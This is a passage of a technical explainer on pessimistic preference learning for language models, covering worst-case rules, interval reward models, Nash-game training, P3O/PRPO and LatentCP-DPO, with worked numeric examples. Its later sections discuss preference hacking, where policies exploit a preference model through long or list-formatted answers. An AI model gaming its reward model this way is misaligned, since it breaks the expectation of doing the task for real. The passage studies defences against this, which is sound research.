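The worst-case rule's choice also depends on the size of the set. With the likelihood sets of Löhr and colleagues, the rule picks C when α is above about 0.67, A when α is between about 0.15 and 0.67, and B when α is below about 0.15. At α = 1, the set contains only the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the rule is no longer cautious. As α approaches zero, the set expands to include every distribution, and the data no longer affect the choice.

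### The price in training

Training needs an objective that ranks all policies, and a rule that eliminates neither A nor C doesn't provide one. If the learner chooses between them by the higher estimated win rate, it picks C, just as it would have without the intervals.

The worst-case rule supplies an objective, but it can sacrifice a lot of quality. At 95 per cent confidence it still selects B. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time, selecting B instead of A lowers the win rate by 0.3. Twelve wins in fifteen comparisons would switch the rule's choice to A, so a few more labels could help more than a better learning algorithm.

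Lower win rates also cannot replace rewards in the usual training procedure, because no reward function can reproduce both 0.44 for A and 0.03 for B. The learner can still maximise the lower win rate against a fixed opponent such as B.

Storing only those lower win rates loses information. In the example with two guidelines, an even mixture of A and C guarantees a win rate of 0.55, because A and C never do badly under the same guideline. But A and C each have a lower win rate of 0.2, and from those numbers alone every mixture of them would seem worse than B. To find the even mixture, the learner has to keep the whole set and search for the worst distribution for each policy it considers, as methods that train policies over sets of preferences do. That search adds computation to every training step.

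### Grading an interval

Developers can use a strictly proper scoring rule to train a model to report single probabilities. Under such a rule, forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.17 for a forecast of 0.9. The negative log-likelihood that developers minimise to fit Bradley–Terry models is also a strictly proper rule.

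Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011; full version 2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a similar result. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well on average as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set, and strictly proper if the honest report also does better under at least one of those distributions.

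This is impossible, as the case of a forecaster who knows nothing about A and B shows. Their interval runs from 0 to 1, which includes certainty that A wins and certainty that B wins. An honest report must score at least as well as any alternative in both cases, so "0 to 1" must score at least as well as "0.8" whoever wins. A forecaster who is sure that the win rate is 0.8 therefore gains nothing by reporting "0.8" instead of "0 to 1". Singh and colleagues prove that a proper score must treat all forecasts alike.

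The theorem also matters to philosophers. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version to argue that two of Jim Joyce's views are incompatible, namely that rational beliefs are those closest to the truth and that sets of probabilities should represent them.

The argument assumes that the score is a single number, that it depends only on the report and the outcome, and that honesty must hold under every distribution in the set. Each reply drops at least one of these assumptions.

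#### Choosing a trade-off

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) scores a forecast by which bets it implies are favorable. It counts two kinds of error: treating a losing bet as favorable, and failing to treat a winning bet as favorable. A wide interval leads to few errors of the first kind and many of the second, and the score adds them up. Konek aims to construct, for any coherent forecast, a score under which no other forecast does better in every outcome. The paper only partly achieves this. Even if the project succeeds, someone has to choose the score, and that choice sets the balance between the two errors.

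Konek also describes a simpler score used to assess COVID-19 forecasts:

width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Suppose α = 0.05 and A wins 80 of its next 100 comparisons with B. The interval from 0.44 to 0.97 has a penalty of 0.53. The interval from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1, and one from 0.85 to 0.90 has a penalty of 2.05. The score therefore discourages both vague and overconfident intervals.

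The score works less well for a single comparison, whose outcome is 0 or 1. The interval from 0.44 to 0.97 has a penalty of 1.73 if A wins and 18.1 if A loses, while the interval from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1 either way. Since most preference datasets compare each pair once, a model trained on this score would learn to report 0 to 1 for most pairs.

#### Grading the decision

Fröhlich and Williamson score a forecast by the loss from the action its user takes, which is the one with the lowest worst-case expected loss. This suits a company that only needs to decide whether to replace B. But the intervals 0.62 to 0.92 and 0.51 to 0.52 both lead the company to choose A, so they get the same score even if A's true win rate is 0.8, which only the first interval contains. Fröhlich and Williamson find that the best-scoring forecast need not be calibrated, whereas the best-scoring single probability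 is.

Singh and colleagues let the user tell the forecaster in advance how they will combine the distributions in the reported set, for example by averaging them or taking the worst case. Paying the forecaster a share of the user's gains then makes honesty one of the best strategies, but other strategies are equally good whenever the combination rule respects unanimous preferences within the set.

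Singh and colleagues make honesty the unique best strategy by having the user randomly pick a point within the forecaster's reported interval and act on that probability. The forecaster knows the distribution of the random choice but not the result. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the interval is 0.44 to 0.97 does best by matching every point the user might pick, which requires reporting both ends correctly.

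This assumes that the forecaster already has an interval and judges their own prospects by the same random point. A preference model starts with only the comparisons. If a developer minimised the randomised Brier score on the running example's data, both ends of A's interval would move to 0.8 and both ends of C's to 1, which are the maximum-likelihood estimates. The score can therefore elicit caution that a forecaster already has, but training a model on it cannot make the model cautious. Singh and colleagues leave machine-learning applications to future work.

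#### Asking for more than one forecast

Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary strictly proper score and ask which single forecasts the forecaster would consider acceptable. The answer depends on the decision rule. If three models give C win rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over B, the acceptable forecasts are exactly those three numbers under E-admissibility and all numbers from 0.5 to 0.9 under maximality.

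The worst-case rule allows only one forecast. Under the Brier score, that forecast is 0.5 if the interval contains 0.5, and otherwise the end of the interval nearest to 0.5. At 95 per cent confidence, the forecast is 0.5 for both A and C against B. At 60 per cent confidence, A's forecast is 0.62 and B's is 0.38, which sum to one. Worst-case forecasting under this score is therefore another form of shrinkage towards one half, and the original limit applies again. The learner should keep the whole interval until it chooses a response, and apply the worst case to that choice.

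#### Calibrating intervals

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a weaker standard, imprecise calibration, which requires the number of events that occur to lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For the eleven comparisons, the 95 per cent intervals for win rates against B allow between 4.5 and 10.7 wins by A and C, which won 9. These intervals meet the standard, but intervals of 0 to 1 for every pair would also meet it, as the paper points out for forecasts in general.

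As with single probabilities, errors can cancel, so a model can pass this test even if its interval is wrong for every pair.

### Reward models that report intervals

*RewardUQ* tests whether existing methods produce useful intervals for language-model responses. Each method gives a response an estimated reward r and an uncertainty u, and the reward interval runs from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a multiplier that the developer sets. The win-rate bounds come from the smallest and largest possible gaps:

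L(a beats b) = σ(lower reward of a − upper reward of b)
U(a beats b) = σ(upper reward of a − lower reward of b)

If a's reward is between 1.5 and 2.5 and b's is between 0.5 and 1.5, the gap is between 0 and 2. a's win rate over b is then between 0.50 and 0.88, and b's win rate over a is between 0.12 and 0.50.

Separate reward intervals for two responses can exaggerate the uncertainty in the gap between their rewards. Suppose one member of an ensemble gives a and b rewards of 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both imply a win rate of 0.73 for a. Intervals that cover each response's two rewards would put the win rate anywhere from 0.27 to 0.95. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* limit this problem with a training penalty that keeps the rewards in each comparison centred on zero.

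#### Four sources of uncertainty

| Method | What it trains | Source of the uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model | Standard deviation of their rewards |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 small sets of added weights throughout the language model | Standard deviation of their rewards |
| DPO with dropout | One DPO policy, run 20 times with random parts switched off | Standard deviation of the implied rewards |
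| Bayesian linear head | One weighted sum of a frozen model's features | Approximate posterior distribution of the weights |

The Bayesian method comes closest to counting evidence. Its uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the response's feature vector and H summarizes the directions in which the compared responses differ. Like the norm in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method, this uncertainty is large when z points in a direction that the comparisons seldom cover.

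The intervals for the running data depend heavily on the settings. Suppose A and C have one feature each and B has none, with a regularisation constant of 0.01 and β = 0.5, both values used in *RewardUQ*. The interval for the win rate over B is then 0.76 to 0.81 for A and 0.74 to 0.89 for C. A pessimist would choose A because its lower bound is slightly higher. But C has only a single win, and its lower bound of 0.74 is far above the exact 95 per cent interval's lower bound of 0.03.

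Part of the reason is a shortcut in the calculation of H. The full formula weights each comparison by the slope of the logistic function, which is at most one quarter. *RewardUQ* omits this factor, as earlier work did, to save computation. Ignoring regularisation, this at least halves the uncertainty, and the small β halves it again compared with using one standard deviation.

#### Tests and results

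The experiments used UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, to tune each method. The training was then repeated on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The test data came from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods used models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation they require.

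For two Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted and observed win rates was below 0.1 for every method. The bound error, which counts only lower bounds that are too high or upper bounds that are too low, was below 0.01. Across all settings, the bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest Qwen model.

A method can achieve small bound errors by using wide intervals, since an interval from 0 to 1 has no error. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks the methods by how often they make confident, correct predictions, with a deduction for confident mistakes. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap, which is the test of interval dominance.

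The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better with a Skywork model than with a general-purpose one, where they did worse than the methods that adjust the whole model. A frozen model's features determine which responses count as similar, and therefore which responses have any evidence behind them. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

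The bound errors are averages over benchmark responses, so rare kinds of response contribute little to them. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates on their own. Its results therefore don't show whether the lower bounds would stay below the true win rates once training pushed a policy toward responses whose bounds are too high.

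## Training a policy against the worst plausible preferences

A learner that keeps a set of plausible win rates can train its policy against the worst of them. "Worst" can mean the win rates at which the policy loses most often, or those that the model's predictions fit most poorly. Researchers have built training methods on both definitions, and the two kinds of method lead to different policies on the eleven comparisons.

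### Preferences as a game

Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses as input. One policy's win rate over another is the probability that its response is preferred, averaged over the responses that the two policies give. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the two policies' win rates sum to one, so the policies are playing a constant-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses.

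The learner looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because the opponent could copy it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy, the Nash equilibrium policy, guarantees one half. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 per cent of the time. Each response then loses to one of the others 80 per cent of the time, but a policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent.

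The two players' positions are interchangeable, so the same policy is best for both. A developer can therefore use self-play, training one model against copies of itself.

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give a practical reason for doing without rewards. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same starting model and data. With a 2-billion-parameter starting model, the general model answered 80.7 per cent of RewardBench's reasoning questions correctly, and the Bradley–Terry model 74.2 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter starting model, the scores were 94.8 and 87.8 per cent. The two models differed little in the other categories.

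### Why each player needs its own bound

Now suppose the learner has a set of plausible preference models instead of one, and judges each policy by its lowest win rate over all opponents and all models in the set. An opponent does best with a single response b. If the win rates of different pairs can vary independently, every win rate against b can also take its lowest value at once. The pessimistic value of a policy is therefore

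W(π) = min over b of [sum over a of π(a) · L(a beats b)]

where L is the lower win rate. The 95 per cent intervals for the running data give these lower win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The win rate of a response against itself is always 0.5. Every other pair of entries, such as 0.44 for A over B and 0.03 for B over A, sums to less than one, so the game is no longer symmetric. Without a KL penalty, the learner's best policy answers A 48 per cent of the time, B 3 per cent and C 49 per cent. The equilibrium opponent answers A 6 per cent of the time, B 48 per cent and C 46 per cent. Self-play would not find the learner's policy, because it trains a policy against a copy of itself and the equilibrium opponent here is a different policy.

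The opponent wants the learner's win rate to be low, so a cautious opponent needs upper bounds on it. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, handle this by solving two games. They take the maximizing player's policy from a game with lower estimates of the payoffs, and the minimizing player's policy from a game with upper estimates. In a preference game, the upper estimates of the win rates follow from the lower ones, so the second game is the first with the players exchanged, and solving one is enough.

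### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du prove that single-policy coverage is not enough in a game. Their condition, unilateral coverage, requires the data to include the equilibrium policy paired with every policy either player might switch to.

They show why with two small games in which the row player wants a high payoff and the column player a low one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
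| Row 2 | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is row 1 and column 1 if the unknown payoff is 0, and row 2 and column 2 if it is 1. If the data contain every cell except the unknown one, they cover the equilibrium of both games, but the learner cannot determine which game it is playing, however much data it has. For any pair of policies it reports, the two players' potential gains from switching add up to at least 0.25 in at least one of the games.

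In the eleven comparisons, B is the only response judges have compared with both others. Unilateral coverage therefore holds only if B is the equilibrium response, but B has the worst record of the three. With a hundred responses, covering the equilibrium response takes 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, but the developer doesn't know in advance which 99.

#### The method of Ye and colleagues

Ye and colleagues apply pessimism to preference games with a KL penalty. The learner fits a preference model by maximum likelihood. It then keeps every candidate model whose predictions on the recorded pairs are close enough to the fitted model's, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models and all opponents.

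The proof resembles the one for a fixed reference response. Leave out the KL penalty, let π̂ be the chosen policy and π* the equilibrium policy, and suppose the set contains the true model. Then

lowest true win rate of π̂ ≥ W(π̂) ≥ W(π*)

so π̂ falls short of the guaranteed one half by at most ½ − W(π*). But W(π*) is itself a minimum over every opponent, including responses that nobody has judged. If the best policy always answers A, its value W is zero, because A might always lose to C. The bound on the shortfall is then one half, which is no guarantee at all.

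Even with good coverage, the theorem needs a lot of data. With 1,000 candidate models and 95 per cent confidence, a model stays in the set if the sum of its squared differences from the fit is less than 9.9. On the eleven comparisons, the largest possible sum is 7.4, so the learner could not rule out any model. With a coverage coefficient of 1, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 would take about 32,000 comparisons.

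Ye and colleagues doubt that language-model data meet the condition. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between a 7-billion-parameter model that might supply the responses and the 2-billion-parameter model to be trained. They conclude that the coverage coefficient is probably very large in practice, and turn to methods that collect new comparisons during training. They also describe a variant that subtracts a margin of error from each estimated win rate. This variant is easier to approximate but requires an uncertainty estimate for every pair.

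Later work still relies on broad coverage. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) measures the difficulty of finding an equilibrium policy by the largest coverage coefficient of any policy. If the reference policy chooses A, B and C in proportion to their shares of the data in the running example, the largest coefficient is C's, which is 22.

Where unilateral coverage holds, the learner may not need pessimism. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) fit the win rates by least squares and compute the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game as if the fit were exact. They prove that the resulting policy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the pessimistic method. The KL penalty keeps the best policy from changing abruptly when the estimated win rates change slightly, so a small estimation error makes the policy worse only in proportion to the square of that error.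 Worst-case training against an unrestricted opponent therefore has a guarantee only under coverage, where its proven rate is slower than that of plain estimation.

### An unseen response gets half the probability

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, show that the pessimistic policy can seek out responses without data. In their example, y1 is certain to beat y2, and no comparison includes y3. The lower win rates are:

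| | Against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| y2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The policy's lower win rate is half its probability of answering y1 if the opponent always answers y1, and half its probability of answering y3 if the opponent always answers y3. The pessimistic value is therefore at most half of the smaller of these probabilities. They sum to at most one, so the smaller is at most one half and the value is at most 0.25. Only the policy that answers y1 half the time and y3 half the time reaches 0.25. Its win rate against y2 is at least 0.5, so an opponent that always answers y2 does not lower the value.

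This happens because the estimates are conservative in both directions. The learner assumes both that y1 always loses to y3 and that y3 always loses to y1. Under these assumptions, an opponent who answers y3 beats every response except y3, so the learner can only protect itself by answering y3 too. For the same reason, the learner puts 49 per cent of the probability on C in the running data.

More unseen responses make the problem worse. With 99 of them, the pessimistic policy would give y1 and each unseen response a probability of 1 per cent, so 99 per cent of its answers would be responses no judge has evaluated. If y1 in fact always beats each unseen response, a policy that always answers y1 would beat the pessimistic policy 99.5 per cent of the time.

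Pessimism about rewards does not have this effect. It gives an unseen response a low reward, so the policy avoids that response. In the game, the opponent can also use the unseen response, and the learner then assumes the plausible preferences that most favour the opponent.

### Restricting the opponent

As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues propose restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover, which removes the last column of the table. Always answering y1 then guarantees at least 0.5, and y3 has no value to the learner because its lower win rate against both remaining opponents is zero.

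In the running data, C makes up 4.5 per cent of appearances. If the opponent can answer only A or B, the pessimistic policy answers A 89 per cent of the time and B 11 per cent, and never answers C. It sometimes answers B because, at 95 per cent confidence, B could beat A up to 56 per cent of the time.

A language model has too many possible responses to list the covered ones, so Gupta and colleagues define covered policies. Their definition uses the mean squared difference between the predictions of any two plausible preference models. For pairs of responses from two covered policies, this difference may be at most κ times the difference for pairs from the policy that produced the data. A policy meets this condition if no response is more than √κ times as common as in the data. Always answering A makes A 2.2 times as common, so meeting the condition this way requires κ to be at least 4.84.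 Always answering C makes C 22 times as common, which requires κ to be at least 484.

The guarantee is that the learned policy π̂ satisfies

P(π̂ beats π) ≥ ½ − 2√(κε)

for every covered policy π, where ε is the largest average difference between two plausible models on pairs from the data policy. With κ = 4.84, guaranteeing a win rate of at least 0.4 requires ε to be about 0.0005, an extremely small disagreement. An intermediate step of the proof is less demanding. It gives ½ minus √κ times the root-mean-square disagreement, which allows a disagreement of about 0.045 for the same guarantee.

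The proof assumes that the set contains the true preference model, that both responses in a pair come independently from the same policy, and that the available policies form a convex class. Huang and colleagues' objection to convexity applies here too. Gupta and colleagues avoid the need for unilateral coverage by setting a weaker goal. Their policy is competitive with covered policies, but an uncovered policy might beat it every time.

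### P3O and PRPO

Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O) is an approximate version of this game for language models. It trains a policy and a preference model together. The policy tries to raise the following quantity, and the preference model tries to lower it:

P(π beats opponent) − β × KL divergence of π from the reference policy + λ × divergence of P from the fitted preference model on data pairs

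The last term replaces the set of plausible models. It penalizes a preference model heavily for contradicting well-supported results and lightly for changing its predictions for rare pairs. In the paper, this term has a minus sign, which would reward the preference model for contradicting the data.

To see the effect on the running data, let the opponent always answer B and weight each pair by its share of the comparisons.

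| Win rate over B | Fitted | λ = 10 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| C | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

At λ = 1, the adversarial model lowers C's win rate far more than A's because contradicting one comparison incurs only a small penalty. At λ = 10, the penalty is too strong for that, and C stays ahead. The number of comparisons affects the result, as it should, but the developer still has to choose how much by setting λ.

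The opponent is a mixture of the data policy and a running average of the policy's own earlier versions. The data policy, weighted by a parameter α, keeps the opponent near responses the data covers. This simplification comes from an upper bound on the original objective. Raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the worst case, so the guarantee does not carry over to P3O.

Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO) is the same algorithm with a Bradley–Terry model, so the adversary can change only the rewards. Also replacing the win rate with its log-odds turns the objective into a reward gap, as in the pessimistic reward methods that compare a policy with a fixed baseline.

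#### Summarisation and helpfulness

Gupta and colleagues first solved the exact game by brute force for three responses, using 500 simulated comparisons. The version with α = 0.1 did consistently well when the rarely sampled response was poor, but methods without pessimism could do better when it was good.

They then trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter model to give helpful answers in Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger language model, compared each output with the starting model's, seeing the pair in both orders. The alternatives were DPO, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE, and Nash-EMA, which plays the preference game against an average of past policies without pessimism.

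On summarisation, the pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, reached higher win rates than all three alternatives and kept them as training continued, while DPO's win rate fell substantially. P3O and PRPO needed almost no KL penalty. Their best β was 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for REINFORCE and 1 for DPO. With a weaker penalty, REINFORCE's predicted win rate stayed near 1 while its evaluated win rate fell steadily.

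On helpfulness, Nash-EMA did about as well against the starting model as the pessimistic methods did, and P3O and PRPO did not beat Nash-EMA in direct comparisons. Nash-EMA's answers were 40 to 50 per cent longer than theirs, and more than half were formatted as lists. When Gupta and colleagues told the judge to prefer answers that were not overly verbose, P3O and PRPO beat Nash-EMA by a wide margin.

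The summarisation result also depends on the judge's instructions, which were to prefer "very short and high quality summaries". P3O and PRPO wrote shorter summaries than the alternatives, so some of their advantage may reflect brevity. Still, long outputs and list formatting are well-known ways to exploit a preference model, and the pessimistic methods largely avoided both.

The language-model experiments used α = 0, which removes the term that keeps the opponent near the data policy. Gupta and colleagues explain that the reference and data policies were similar, so α would have made little difference. The results support training against an adversarial preference model, but they do not test the restriction that fixes the y3 example.

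### The worst case over predictions

A learner can also apply the worst case to the preference model's fit. Suppose the model predicts a win rate of p and the true win rate is q. The expected log-likelihood of a comparison is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The learner knows only that q lies in some interval, and chooses the p whose lowest expected log-likelihood over that interval is highest.

If the interval contains one half, the best choice is p = ½. To prove this, note that the worst case is no better than the value at q = ½, which is

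½ log p + ½ log(1 − p) = ½ log[p(1 − p)]

The product p(1 − p) is at most ¼, and it equals ¼ only at p = ½. So the worst case is at most −log 2, and it is lower than that for any other p. At p = ½ the expected log-likelihood is −log 2 for every q, so p = ½ maximizes the worst case.

If the whole interval lies above one half, the best prediction p is its lower end l. When p = l, the expected log-likelihood increases with q, so the worst case is q = l. At q = l, the expected log-likelihood is highest when p = l, so no other prediction can have a better worst case. By symmetry, if the interval lies below one half, the best prediction is its upper end. Worst-case reasoning gives the same forecast under the Brier score.

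The 95 per cent confidence intervals for A and C against B both contain one half, so the rule treats A's eight wins in ten comparisons the same as C's single win. All three responses get the same reward, so training with a KL penalty returns the reference policy.

#### LatentCP-DPO

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, build this kind of worst case into DPO. They train an initial DPO policy on one part of the labelled data and use another part to calibrate conformal prediction sets, which contain the true winner with probability at least 1 − γ. They then convert each set into a range of plausible reward gaps:

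- If the set names one winner, that response's win rate is at least 1 − γ/α, where α is a second error level larger than γ.
- If the set contains both responses or neither, any win rate is plausible.

The final step is to train a new policy on unlabelled pairs by maximising the worst-case expected log-likelihood. If γ/α is below one half, the objective for a pair with one named winner is highest at a win rate of 1 − γ/α. For every other pair, it is highest at one half, as in the proof above.

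As long as the policy favours the named winner, the objective is identical to label smoothing with ε = γ/α, so it too does not depend on the number of comparisons. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, every named winner has a target of 0.75. An initial DPO policy trained on the running data would be more confident about C than about A, but if the conformal sets name both as winners over B, both get this target.

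The coverage guarantee follows from Markov's inequality. The sets miss the true winner with probability at most γ, so the true preference distribution gives outcomes outside the set an average probability of at most γ. By the inequality, this probability exceeds γ/α in at most a fraction α of cases. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the range therefore contains the true reward gap with probability at least 1 − α. If the model's probabilities are wrong by Δ on average, the bound on the probability of missing the true gap rises from α to α(1 + Δ/γ). In the example, an average error of 0.05 doubles this bound from 20 to 40 per cent.

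Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average. It also applies to the range, not the trained prediction, so when the range allows any win rate, a prediction of one half can be far above the true rate.

The targets introduce a bias that more unlabelled pairs cannot remove. If a named winner's true win rate is 0.9 and its target is 0.75, more training pairs bring the policy closer to the target, not to the truth. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form. In some problems, the policy's shortfall is at least proportional to

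d/n + (1 − 2γ/α)² × (γ + 1/m)

with a probability of at least 1/16 once the initial policy has come out in a particular way. Here d measures the complexity of the policy class, n is the number of unlabelled pairs and m the number of calibration pairs. Only d/n shrinks as unlabelled pairs accumulate. Their simulations with rankings also levelled off above zero, and levelled off higher when the worst case covered every possible ranking distribution.

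The main experiments used six-response rankings from the Nectar dataset and an 8-billion-parameter language model. Averaged over 50 coverage levels and three training runs, the new policy's prediction sets were 2.78 per cent smaller than those of ordinary DPO, which means slightly more informative rankings at the same coverage. Its accuracy on pairs was practically the same, at 66.6 per cent compared with 66.5 per cent for DPO. Neither measure shows whether the policy avoids poorly tested responses.

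Those experiments set γ to 0.2 and α to 0.3, so γ/α was two-thirds. In the pairwise version, any ratio of one half or more moves the target to one half even for named winners, so the same settings would remove every preference from the training objective.

### Value and prediction compared

The table applies each worst case to the running data. The likelihood row assumes training on the two compared pairs with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability. The other rows have no KL penalty.

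| Worst case over | Policy with 95% intervals | Policy with 60% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against B | B | A |
| Win rate against any opponent | A 48%, B 3%, C 49% | A 50%, C 50% |
| Win rate against opponents answering A or B | A 89%, B 11% | A |
| Log-likelihood of the predictions | A, B and C one third each | A 45%, B and C 27.5% each |

The difference comes from what the learner could lose. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about C limits the worst prediction error by giving C an even chance of beating B. A learner that must choose one of the three responses limits its worst result against B by assuming that C wins only 3 per cent of the time. The even chance is cautious as a forecast, but it treats C as being as good as B on the basis of one comparison.

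Caution about policy value also has a weakness, because the result depends on the choice of opponent. The learner never answers C at either confidence level when the opponent is restricted to A and B, but with an unrestricted opponent, the same lower win rates make C one of the learner's two most common answers.
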